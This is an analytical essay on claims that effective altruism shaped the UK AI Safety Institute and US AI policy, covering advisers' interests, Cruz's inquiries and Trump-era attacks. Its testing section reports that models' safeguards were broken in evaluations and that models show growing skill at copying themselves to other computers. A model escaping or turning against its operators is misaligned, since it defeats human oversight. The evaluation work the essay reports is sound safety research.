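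The same records contain better evidence for the ideology charge than the total. Adam Gleave, who wrote up the grant for the Long-Term Future Fund, hoped that the laboratory would recruit students with little previous exposure to AI safety and change how more senior researchers think. The fund was openly trying to spread a concern through academic computer science. But Krueger already shared that concern. On his Future of Life Institute profile page, he wrote that he entered the field because he was worried about advanced AI, particularly existential risk. The fund backed him because he had already done safety research that it admired.

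#### Yoshua Bengio

Nearly all of the case against Bengio concerns his ties to companies. Google gave Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, $4.5 million over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020 and $1.5 million in 2022. Bengio also co-founded Element AI, which the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020. ServiceNow agreed to pay $10 million to key employees, including Bengio, and kept him as a research adviser.

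The payments from ServiceNow are the more personal interest, and the company did sell software to British public bodies. But the Taskforce worked on frontier models, and The Citizens did not show how the Taskforce's decisions could have helped ServiceNow. Google's gifts went to an institute and supported a very large research centre. If they had made Bengio protective of Google, he would hardly have signed the March 2023 letter that asked all the laboratories to pause. The Citizens might answer that companies profit from talk of doom because it distracts from their present conduct. In that case any warning from Bengio, stern or mild, would serve Google, and nothing he could have said would count against the theory.

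His link with effective altruism is through his former student Krueger, who helped Mila get a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy. That is a small connection for one of the most cited scientists in the world, who had many other sources of research money open to him.

#### Matt Clifford

Clifford was Sunak's joint representative for the summit, on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, an investment firm he had co-founded. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in the firm in 2017 and again in 2022, when it raised £130 million. Hassabis still ran DeepMind, by then part of Google, and the government quoted him when it announced the summit.

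The briefing overstates its case in calling Clifford "deep in Google money". The investors it names are two individuals, not Google, and one of them, Suleyman, had by then left Google and was running a competitor. The underlying point is still good, because Clifford was arranging a summit at which Google DeepMind was a leading participant while DeepMind's chief executive owned part of Clifford's business. The official biography mentions Entrepreneur First but not its shareholders.

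It is less clear how this interest would influence Clifford. The Citizens argued that big companies wanted to shut out newer competitors, but Clifford's firm makes its money from start-ups, which would be among those shut out. Neither version of the investigation offers any evidence that Clifford had ties to effective altruism, although the Byline Times headline referred to "the Spectre of Effective Altruism".

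### The rest of the board, the staff and the rules

The Citizens profiled three of the seven advisory board members. The other four were Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security; and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Security officials held three seats and a known supporter of effective altruism held one, so the board leaned mainly towards national security. A critic could reasonably call it narrow, since it had no specialist in discrimination, labour or consumer protection.

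The partner organisations fit the critics' account better. The first progress report names six: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, RAND, the Center for AI Safety, the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to help design tests of social effects. Open Philanthropy had funded the first four. Few other groups had studied catastrophic risk from AI models, so a government working quickly would have chosen several of these four even after a neutral search, and would then have received a good deal of advice from people who shared a funder.

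Recruitment probably had a similar effect. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had one specialist in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate to join. To attract more, the Taskforce argued in its second progress report, quoted by Computer Weekly, that it could not compete with companies on pay but could "compete on mission". As with Horizon's applicants, those who joined probably already thought the danger was serious.

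The Taskforce did recruit against that tendency. In October, when it announced that Jade Leung was joining from OpenAI, it also named Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, as a research director. The expert panel that reviewed the summit's background paper, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), included Bengio and Christiano but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, and Irene Solaiman, who studies the social effects of models.

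By February 2024 the institute had lost both Krueger, the researcher critics had objected to most, and Chowdhury, its best-known expert on present harms, whose appointment it had announced about three months earlier. Hogarth wrote that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy after six months, and that the institute and Chowdhury would find other ways to work together, partly so that she could focus on her own projects. On the same day he named Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead research on societal impacts, and Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, as another research director.

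The rules on conflicts of interest were the department's normal ones, plus the standard limits on jobs after leaving government. The department did not reply when The Citizens asked what this meant in practice. The progress report did not show which interests any adviser had declared, sold or kept, so The Citizens had to work from company news and grant databases. A published register of interests might have prevented some of The Citizens' mistakes.

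### Why ministers turned to safety

On 24 April 2023 the government still described the Taskforce mainly in terms of capability and adoption. About six weeks later, on 7 June, it announced a summit on AI safety. An explanation of this shift should account for what happened in between.

Most of the people The Citizens investigated arrived too late to have caused the government's focus on frontier AI safety from inside the Taskforce. The government announced the roles of Christiano, Krueger and Bengio in September. Hogarth was appointed eleven days after the summit was announced. Two months before his appointment, he had published an essay in the Financial Times warning of a race to "God-like AI", so ministers knew his views when they chose him. Rajkumar is a more plausible source of inside influence. He joined in April and, Hogarth wrote, "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on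 frontier AI safety. The Citizens did not discuss him, and it is unclear from Hogarth's remark whether Rajkumar changed ministers' minds or helped them do what they already wanted.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains why ministers were paying attention to AI. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the institute's founding paper. But four months after the release, her department published a white paper about growth, so ChatGPT's success more easily explains why the government created an AI taskforce than why the taskforce's purpose suddenly changed.

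Two developments in May did fall within the six weeks: the scientists' warnings, from Hinton's departure from Google to the statement on extinction, and Sunak's meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They are hard to separate because the three executives also signed the statement. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, told the Lords committee that big technology firms had largely shaped the summit's narrow view of risk. The companies had an interest in what followed, since a voluntary testing agreement burdens them less than a law would. But they could not have convinced ministers of the danger so easily if independent scientists had been dismissing it.

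The wish for a British role probably determined the policy's form. The founding paper repeatedly calls the institute the first of its kind, says Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country, and aims to make it "a global hub". Britain could not match American companies in building models, but it could convene governments and test what others had built. That ambition cannot explain why ministers chose safety, because a summit on AI in medicine would have suited it just as well.

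The security agencies may also have mattered more than The Citizens acknowledged. Hogarth told the Lords committee that there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge", and the government's background paper for the summit drew on previously classified material. Officials who already worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons could see without effective altruists' help that a new technology might make both easier.

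The most likely explanation combines these accounts. ChatGPT drew ministers' attention to AI, the warnings and meetings in May focused that attention on its dangers, and national ambition led to the summit. Effective altruism contributed through the warnings, because Open Philanthropy had funded the organisation behind the May statement, and later by supplying experts. Ministers' private papers could change this explanation, but under the usual rules they will stay closed until the 2040s.

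### The Lords committee on capture and groupthink

The most thorough parliamentary response came from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which heard 41 expert witnesses and published its findings in February 2024. The committee worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. It said this could happen through lobbying by companies, or because officials who lack technical knowledge come to depend on a small pool of private experts. It added that groupthink could do similar damage if one viewpoint became dominant and nobody challenged it systematically.

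This describes the Taskforce's problem better than The Citizens did. It does not depend on bad faith or secret allegiance, and it fits a department that had one frontier AI specialist in June 2023 and had to find the rest quickly. The committee never named effective altruism in the text of these passages, although it cited Politico's article on Sunak and the "doomers" in its footnotes. It also repeated a report that big technology firms were paying the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI.

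Some witnesses had interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned against letting large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" based on speculative claims about risk. The firm invests in smaller AI companies that such a cartel would shut out. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor whose chair was named after DeepMind, gave the same warning about regulatory capture, against the apparent interest of the chair's sponsor.

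The committee looked closely at Hogarth, about whom The Citizens had said little. Hogarth and his investment platform had invested a good deal of money in companies in the field he was about to oversee, and he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in businesses that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. The committee questioned him in public and the department's top official in private. It wrote that there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. But it criticised the department for setting no deadline to confirm that he had dealt with the conflicts, and for publishing too little about how he would do so. It asked for a public statement within six months of any such appointment.

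The committee recommended countering groupthink through outside criticism of policy papers, teams assigned to argue against proposals, and public consultation on technical standards. It also wanted UK AISI to appoint advisers with expertise beyond security, including ethicists and social scientists. These measures would help whether the dominant view came from a company, a ministry or a movement.

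On the risks themselves, the committee divided what The Citizens had lumped together:

| Kind of risk | What the committee meant by it | Its judgment in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate security risks | Cheaper and easier cyberattacks, fraud, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation | Already credible; the government should act faster |
| Catastrophic | Roughly 1,000 or more deaths in the UK, or over £10 billion in damage | Not likely within three years, but possible |
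| Existential | A global threat to human life | Almost certain not to occur within three years, and highly likely not to within ten |

The committee called wider concern about existential risk exaggerated and said it must not distract policymakers. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, blamed technology firms for some of the "exaggerated predictions of an AI driven apocalypse", according to UKAuthority's *Lords urge government to be less cautious about AI*. The committee thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow view of safety. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, had told it that ministers had gone into a "tunnel of safety and security risks".

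Critics of the Taskforce could quote all of this, but the committee still wanted the government to work on catastrophic risk. It was troubled by the lack of agreed warning signs for a catastrophe, which it called an "intelligence blind spot", and wanted UK AISI to publish an assessment of how one might happen. It also said that relying on a few companies' voluntary promises would be naive, and called for mandatory safety tests of the riskiest models, which went further than anything Sunak had proposed. After looking at the evidence, peers who were plainly free of the movement's influence wanted both less talk of extinction and stricter tests.

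The committee had little hard data behind its forecasts. Stuart Russell of Berkeley told members that language models could not make and carry out long-term plans, but that he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. The committee's ten-year judgment was more confident. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks, which makes that judgment look less secure, although nothing the committee would class as catastrophic has happened in Britain.

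### What the institute has tested and published

By February 2024 UK AISI had begun testing models before their release. It worked in four areas: misuse for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, effects on society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of companies' safeguards. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a sceptic about existential risk, had welcomed the institute because he hoped it would bring "hard data" to a field full of wild speculation.

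The AI Safety Institute published its first test results in May 2024, covering five models from major laboratories. Several answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates, and could solve simple hacking problems meant for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. All five gave harmful answers after basic attempts to get round their safeguards. None could plan and carry out long sequences of actions, and the institute's decision to publish that finding suggests it was not intent on spreading alarm.

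The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Its testers had found a general way to defeat the safeguards of every system they examined, although this took hours instead of minutes on some newer models. Success rates on simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but the institute thought models were still unlikely to copy themselves in realistic conditions.

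The hacking and safeguard tests measure what models do now, and anyone who doubts them can ask for the tasks and the scoring. The work on loss of control involves more conjecture. A test of self-copying shows that a model has a skill, but does not show whether it would ever use that skill against its operators. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving writes that he spends most of his time on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe, including for future models strong enough that having the wrong goals would be a serious concern. Such work has to reason before the evidence is available, as engineers do when they assess a reactor that nobody has built. By his account, most of the technical work in early 2024 was empirical testing.

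The fear that the institute would mostly pursue speculation has therefore not come true. The charge that it would distract from present harms has held up better in one respect. The founding paper promised tests for biased outputs, discrimination and harm to privacy. On 14 February 2025 the new Labour government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses such as fraud and child abuse images. Those are present harms too, and the institute also studies how AI influences people and how society can adapt to it. But discrimination, the subject critics had raised most often, was no longer a focus. A Labour minister made that decision on national security grounds, a year after Krueger left.

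The institute now has more than 100 technical staff. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. It has also supported the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Bengio that involves more than 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 governments. Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI, a research centre that Open Philanthropy has funded, so critics of the movement may discount the article's praise, though the early access is a matter of fact.

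The institute's access to models before release is also its main weakness, because it depends on companies' cooperation. At its founding, the institute said it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. Several of its leaders have come from the industry: Leung, now vice-chair, from OpenAI; a research director from Google DeepMind; and Hogarth and the director, Henry de Zoete, from technology investing. The institute therefore has reason to avoid offending the companies it tests, and in May 2024 it published its results without naming the models. If it disclosed which companies had seen its findings before publication and what changes they had requested, outsiders could check for the capture that the Lords committee feared.

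## Senator Cruz's inquiries into AI fellows and nonprofits

The House of Lords committee took evidence in public and published its conclusions. The nearest American equivalent was a series of letters from Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024. Between July and November that year, Cruz wrote to four federal agencies, RAND and the attorney general, turning charges made in the press into a Senate investigation. Democrats controlled the Senate, so Cruz could request documents but not subpoena them. There is no record of a published reply to any of the letters, a release of documents or a finding that anyone broke a rule.

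### The letters of 1 July 2024

The first four letters went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Commerce and Transportation Departments and the National Science Foundation (NSF). In the letter to Commerce, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted online, Cruz asked who had done the work for President Biden's executive order. The order had asked agencies for more than 100 actions. In April 2024 the White House announced that they had finished everything due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people into AI roles. Cruz suggested that the work might have been done by staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), whose salaries could be paid by outside organisations.

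Cruz himself suggested that agencies could instead have paused other projects or given existing staff extra duties. Either was plausible, since most of the tasks were guidance, studies and plans. The question did not apply to the FTC because, as Cruz acknowledged in a footnote to his letter to the agency, the order only encouraged independent agencies to act and set them no deadlines (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

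For evidence of outside influence he relied on three press reports:

- Politico's October 2023 article on the fellows, as the source for critics' "reasonable concerns" that they were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders.
- A March 2022 Politico article on Eric Schmidt's funding of posts in the White House science office.
- A March 2024 New York Post article, which Cruz cited for the claim that Dustin Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce Departments.

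Cruz concluded from these examples that large AI companies were steering policy from the inside, but no company paid anyone in any of them. Schmidt had left Google and Moskovitz had left Facebook, although both still had large technology investments. The letters to Commerce, the FTC and NSF do not mention Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, the fact that would have helped Cruz most. The Schmidt example also had little to do with catastrophic risk. In that case, Cruz objected to the science office's work on "algorithmic discrimination", which he called an alarmist phrase. Other critics had accused the network of drawing attention away from that subject.

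Cruz added two names that his staff had found in public profiles. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI before joining the US AI Safety Institute, and Tantum Collins of the National Security Council had spent five years at Google DeepMind. Cruz worried that such officials might see companies' confidential data, which is a reasonable concern when the official used to work for a competitor. He did not say that either man was on loan or had an outside salary. He also called Christiano the institute's head, a post Elizabeth Kelly held, and missed Christiano's more recent role as a trustee at Anthropic.

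The press release stated the charge more firmly than Cruz's letters did. In the letters, Cruz wrote that the reports raised "the question whether" outside groups were improperly influencing policy. The headline of the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, presented company funding as a fact.

Cruz's requests for information were better than his argument. He asked each agency to list everyone working there under the IPA or a similar programme, with their title, office and AI work, and to provide each written agreement. He also asked how many people the agency had hired for AI since October 2023, how many had taken on AI alongside other duties, and how many had moved to it full-time. The agencies had two weeks to answer. The agreements would have been the most useful part because the standard form records what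 each side will pay, although they would not have shown who funded the organisation lending the employee.

Congress also had an ordinary budgetary reason to ask. The Commerce Department wanted money for 39 more posts, most of them for AI work at its standards agency, but had not said how many AI staff it already had. The FTC wanted ten people to work on technology in advertising. In the letter to NSF, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also released, Cruz complained that the foundation had requested support for 1,630 IPA positions without saying where the people would come from. That number is probably a misreading, because 1,630 looks like NSF's whole staff, which has usually included about 1,400 career employees and some 200 scientists on loan from research institutions.

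### Missing records on borrowed staff

Cruz's best evidence was a January 2022 audit by the Government Accountability Office, published before the dispute over AI fellows began. *Personnel Mobility Program* examined how the Defense and Energy Departments, NASA and the General Services Administration used the IPA. The Energy Department told the auditors that 53 outsiders had started assignments there between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, but the Office of Personnel Management's central database showed only one.

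OPM required agencies to report outsiders they formally appointed, but not those who came on detail, who remained employees of the organisation that lent them. All four agencies used only details. As a result, OPM could not tell the auditors how many people were on loan across the government, or even within a single agency.

GAO recommended that OPM start collecting the numbers. OPM refused, saying new reporting rules would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the programme. GAO replied that OPM could simply ask agencies for their lists regularly, as the auditors had just done. Most of the agencies had kept accurate records, though the Defense Department could not count assignments in some of its branches. Much of the information Cruz wanted in 2024 therefore probably existed, but was spread across different personnel offices.

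Cruz wrote that the IPA let agencies obtain talent "at no cost while avoiding oversight and transparency", but the GAO audit contradicts him on cost. In the agreements GAO read, agencies most often repaid the lender for all or most of the person's salary and benefits. They also checked borrowed staff for financial conflicts of interest in the same way as permanent staff. GAO's sample was small, included none of the four agencies Cruz wrote to and predated the AI order, so AI fellows in 2024 may have had different terms. Cruz cited the audit on missing records but left out what it found about pay.

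The agencies mostly filled these posts through existing partnerships or professional contacts, without advertising them. Cruz also passed over this finding, though it would have helped his case. In a field as small as AI safety, this practice would favour people whom officials already knew, regardless of who paid them.

In April 2024 a White House task force recommended that agencies consider using such exchange programmes more. So the government was planning to expand them without knowing how large they were, and Cruz was right to object.

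### The letter to RAND

On 13 September 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election, Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, about RAND's part in Biden's order. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz repeated the charge about funding and added a new one, alleging that the administration meant to use AI rules to control what Americans could see and share, and that the organisations shaping those rules had already helped it to censor social media.

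Cruz bases his censorship charge against RAND on its research. The Department of Homeland Security hired RAND in 2021 to study which of the department's missions were vulnerable to false information, and in 2022, without competitive bidding, to draw up a research agenda on countering it. RAND also published a report on tracking falsehoods in virtual worlds and a paper that discussed requirements for content moderation by AI companies. Cruz gives no instance of RAND asking a platform to remove a post. The paper on AI came out in April 2024, six months after Biden signed the executive order on AI, so it is poor evidence of what RAND contributed to the order.

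Cruz opened the letter with a quotation about a "widespread censorship campaign", taken from a dissent in the Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri*. The majority ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue and did not decide whether the government had censored anyone.

The order does not fit the charge well. The part of Section 4 that came closest to speech dealt with detecting and labelling AI-generated content, and it did not tell companies what opinions a model could express.

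Cruz's claims about money and personal ties are easier to check:

| Claim in the letter | What other records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 | Gifts of $5.5 million in April and $10.5 million in October | Correct |
| Open Philanthropy is "the charitable arm of these AI companies", Anthropic and OpenAI | Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and it gave OpenAI a grant | Wrong |
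| Matheny is one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | VentureBeat reported that he was a member until the end of 2023 | Out of date |
| Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, "just left" OpenAI's board | She left in November 2023 | Correct, but ten months old |
| The order lets officials monitor every company that develops, or considers developing, an AI model | Developers had to report only on models above a very high computing threshold | Wrong |

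Cruz's argument would have lost little if he had corrected the two errors about Anthropic. He could have written accurately that RAND's donor was financed by a couple who owned part of Anthropic, a connection worth asking about. Matheny was still a trustee in October 2023, when the White House finished the order. Cruz's source for the trusteeship was Anthropic's announcement, which was a year old when he cited it.

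McCauley is a strange example of OpenAI's influence. She had voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the Reuters story that Cruz cites about her is about former directors who warned against letting the company govern itself.

Cruz wrote in the letter that Matheny sat on the Horizon Institute's board, citing Horizon's website as it stood that day. RAND also took Horizon's fellows, so if a RAND project depended on one, Matheny had a role at both organizations. That is not improper in itself, since nonprofits often share directors, but it deserved more attention than Cruz gave it because it makes it harder to treat RAND and Horizon as independent sources of advice.

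Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in the order in detail. He also wanted the names of everyone there who had advised on it, everyone RAND had since hired from the federal government, and everyone whose work at RAND had been funded by another organisation since January 2021. He asked about federal grants on misinformation or AI and, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), requested a list of meetings. He set a deadline of 27 September and gave an address for whistleblowers. The question about outside funding was the most useful because it would have identified fellows without requiring proof of their beliefs.

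### The Centre for the Governance of AI

On 21 November 2024 Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit research centre that was about to host a conference in San Francisco with the UK AI Safety Institute. He argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The Act requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a "foreign principal", such as a foreign government or organisation, to register and disclose their activities and payments.

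A foreign agent must act at the request of a foreign principal, under its direction or with its money, and must try to influence American policy or opinion. Cruz had good evidence on the second condition. In the letter, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he noted that GovAI had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at one of the Senate's AI forums and sent staff to meet policymakers in Washington. A draft federal guide to preventing misuse of AI models cited GovAI's work several times.

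Cruz showed that GovAI was based in Britain, had mostly foreign directors and did research with the British institute, but he did not show that the British government directed or paid for its lobbying. He could have argued more carefully that GovAI itself was the foreign principal and that its American branch, which he called a shell with a "virtual office", was the agent. He came close to this but then wrote that GovAI "qualifies as a 'principal of a foreign agent'" and should register, although the Foreign Agents Registration Act puts that duty on agents. He also asserted that no exemption applied, but he discussed only the academic one and not the one for activities that do not mainly serve a foreign interest.

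The letter mentions neither effective altruism nor Open Philanthropy, an American funder of GovAI whose support would weaken the suggestion that GovAI works for foreign funders. Cruz described GovAI as focused on "left-wing social policy" because its website listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, but the conference he objected to was about severe risks from frontier models. In earlier letters he had presented the network as a front for technology companies, whereas in this one he presented GovAI, part of the same network, as an arm of European regulators.

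Cruz asked the Justice Department to provide GovAI's registration date, if there was one, and the department's correspondence with GovAI by 12 December. The department did not immediately comment. GovAI said it knew of the request and would cooperate fully with the authorities "if required". Coulter, reporting for Reuters, and FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* both carried a statement in which GovAI called itself "a strictly independent organisation".

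Prosecutors had less reason to take up such a case after February 2025, when the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, told them to bring criminal charges under the Act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Legislators still invoke the Act against AI advocacy, but now mostly with China in mind. In a letter listed in a tracker by ICNL, a group that follows nonprofit law, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to stop construction of American data centres. In July 2026 the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) published a request for a similar review of AI advocacy funded by "adversarial governments".

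### After Republicans won the Senate

When Axios first reported the July letters, it suggested that a Republican victory in November could lead to a lengthy investigation. Republicans won, and in January 2025 Cruz became the committee's chairman, which gave him far more power to demand documents. Three months later he opened an inquiry into an AI nonprofit, though that nonprofit had different concerns.

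The Future of Privacy Forum works on present harms involving privacy and bias. In a letter of 7 April, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Cruz used his position as chairman to ask how the group had used federal grants meant to support the "equitable use of AI", and about its work with state legislators. He also accused it of hiding its past, because it had retitled an old press release to remove the reference to Biden's order. He did not mention effective altruism, Open Philanthropy or fellows. No result of that inquiry is on record either.

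Some recipients may have replied to Cruz even though no results have been published. Agencies often reply to senators privately, and ICNL's *Congressional Investigations*, which tracks inquiries into nonprofits, leaves out the replies. According to Cruz's letters to Commerce, NSF and the FTC, his staff had already contacted each agency and heard nothing. RAND later gave Fox News a short account of its work on the order, but in response to a reporter rather than to Cruz. Good Ventures lists another Open Philanthropy gift to RAND in May 2025, so the inquiry did not cut off RAND's funding.

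Since January 2025, Cruz has led the Senate Commerce Committee and the Trump administration has controlled the agencies' files. Both would have had a motive to publish proof that a technology billionaire had bought influence over Biden's AI policy. Neither has done so, but this is only weak evidence that the files contain no such proof, because Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order that January and Cruz may have lost interest.

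The Washington Examiner covered the subject again in April 2026, quoting the July letters as criticism of the IPA arrangements and reporting no findings from them. Cruz's office did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

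## The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism

Senator Cruz accused the Biden administration of letting a hidden network write its AI policy. From 2025, the people making such accusations were running the executive branch. Their focus shifted from who was advising officials, the main question for critics in 2023, to who had frightened the public about AI.

### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

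According to Platformer, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that companies asking for regulation might only want to crush their future competitors. Cruz made the conflict-of-interest charge in the same form. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, sharpened it that October, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

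In a November post on X, Sacks made the broader claim that Americans' distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said effective-altruist billionaires had financed with $1 billion (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor.

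Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks", and said leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. It described the work it supported as thoughtful and nonpartisan. It thus responded to the accusation of doom-mongering, but not to the claim that its grants had changed public opinion.

Weiss-Blatt's research supports part of what Sacks said, since a few donors do pay for a large share of this work. But her total covers money to "study or mitigate" existential risk, and much of that money pays for work that isn't aimed at the public. The grants to Horizon, RAND and CSET, for example, paid for fellows and research. Some money did go to groups that sought publicity, such as the one behind the 2023 statement on extinction, and Semafor has reported that critics of AI paid for coverage at leading newsrooms. The $1 billion total does not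 separate out spending on publicity, so it cannot show whether donors bought a publicity campaign.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the hundreds of groups on the map were "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt claimed. Adelstein supports the movement, but the point is sound, because groups can share a funder and a vocabulary without anyone directing them.

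### The polling comparison with China

Sacks cited a survey as proof that "propaganda money" had worked. In it, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39% in the United States. The figures match those in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which took them from a 2024 Ipsos survey about products and services that use AI.

Many things besides donors could explain the gap. The Chinese government controls the media and promotes AI as a national project, and Ipsos cautions that its online samples in China are more urban and better educated than the general population. Opinion in other rich countries was much like opinion in the United States, even though American organisations received most of the money Sacks complained about. In the same survey, 40% of Canadians and 36% of Dutch respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks.

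The trend over time is a better test, and it is evidence against Sacks's claim. The American figure in the Ipsos surveys rose by four points between 2022 and 2024, when the movement's warnings first reached a mass audience. A successful campaign against AI should have lowered that figure.

A Pew Research Center series fits the claim better. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The pause letter and the statement on extinction came out in those months, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time. The rise could therefore reflect the warnings, the technology, or both.

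Adelstein said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not about the dangers billionaires discuss. Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025) also found deep concern about AI in "poll after poll", particularly among young people and those nervous about getting or keeping a job. A campaign about extinction is unlikely to have caused fears of unemployment, although it might make people more willing to believe other bad news about AI.

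On the other side, a political action committee called Leading the Future had about $100 million to defend the growth of AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on AI safety standards. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, the attack boosted Bores's campaign for Congress. This is only one case, but it is a reason to doubt that large sums reliably buy the opinion donors want.

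### Pete Hegseth and the dispute with Anthropic

The administration's first well-known attack on the movement by name concerned a military contract with Anthropic worth roughly $200 million. Officials renegotiating the contract in early 2026 insisted that the company's Claude models be available for "all lawful purposes", according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, a former technology executive and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued that a company could not sell AI to the department and then refuse to let it "do Department of War things".

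Anthropic refused two uses that the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026) describes as mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous military operations that no human could switch off. Coons, a Democrat who sided with the company, called these limits commonsense policies that most Americans support.

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk. The Effective Altruism Forum thread *Department of War* reproduces Hegseth's post, in which he accuses Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to strong-arm the military, and calls its terms of service "defective altruism". Hegseth was writing about who decides how the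 armed forces use a product, but Forlini quotes some of his words beside statements from September, where a reader could easily take them for part of the later campaign against fears of AI.

The post gives no evidence that Anthropic drew its two limits from effective altruism. Civil liberties groups opposed mass surveillance long before the movement existed, and many people with no interest in it want a human in control of weapons. The company has a history with the movement, but Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, points out that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Émile Torres, a philosopher and longtime critic of the movement, disputes how much that matters and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Even if Torres is right,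 the contract terms should be judged by what they allow and forbid.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the department's actions were "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment" (CNN, reprinted in CDR Salamander, 2026, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*). In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) treated the case as a warning to officials who attack businesses on social media. But in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one.

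### The campaign of September 2026

The September attacks followed several warnings from the AI industry. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan 2026), an essay very critical of the movement's culture, quotes a note in which he warned that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk also called for slower development.

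On 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The same day the X account of the Department of War's chief technology officer posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". At about the same time Michael, who is both chief technology officer and under secretary, told Fox News that a dystopian and "deep-rooted ideology" was behind calls for AI safety. Three days later Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was using memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

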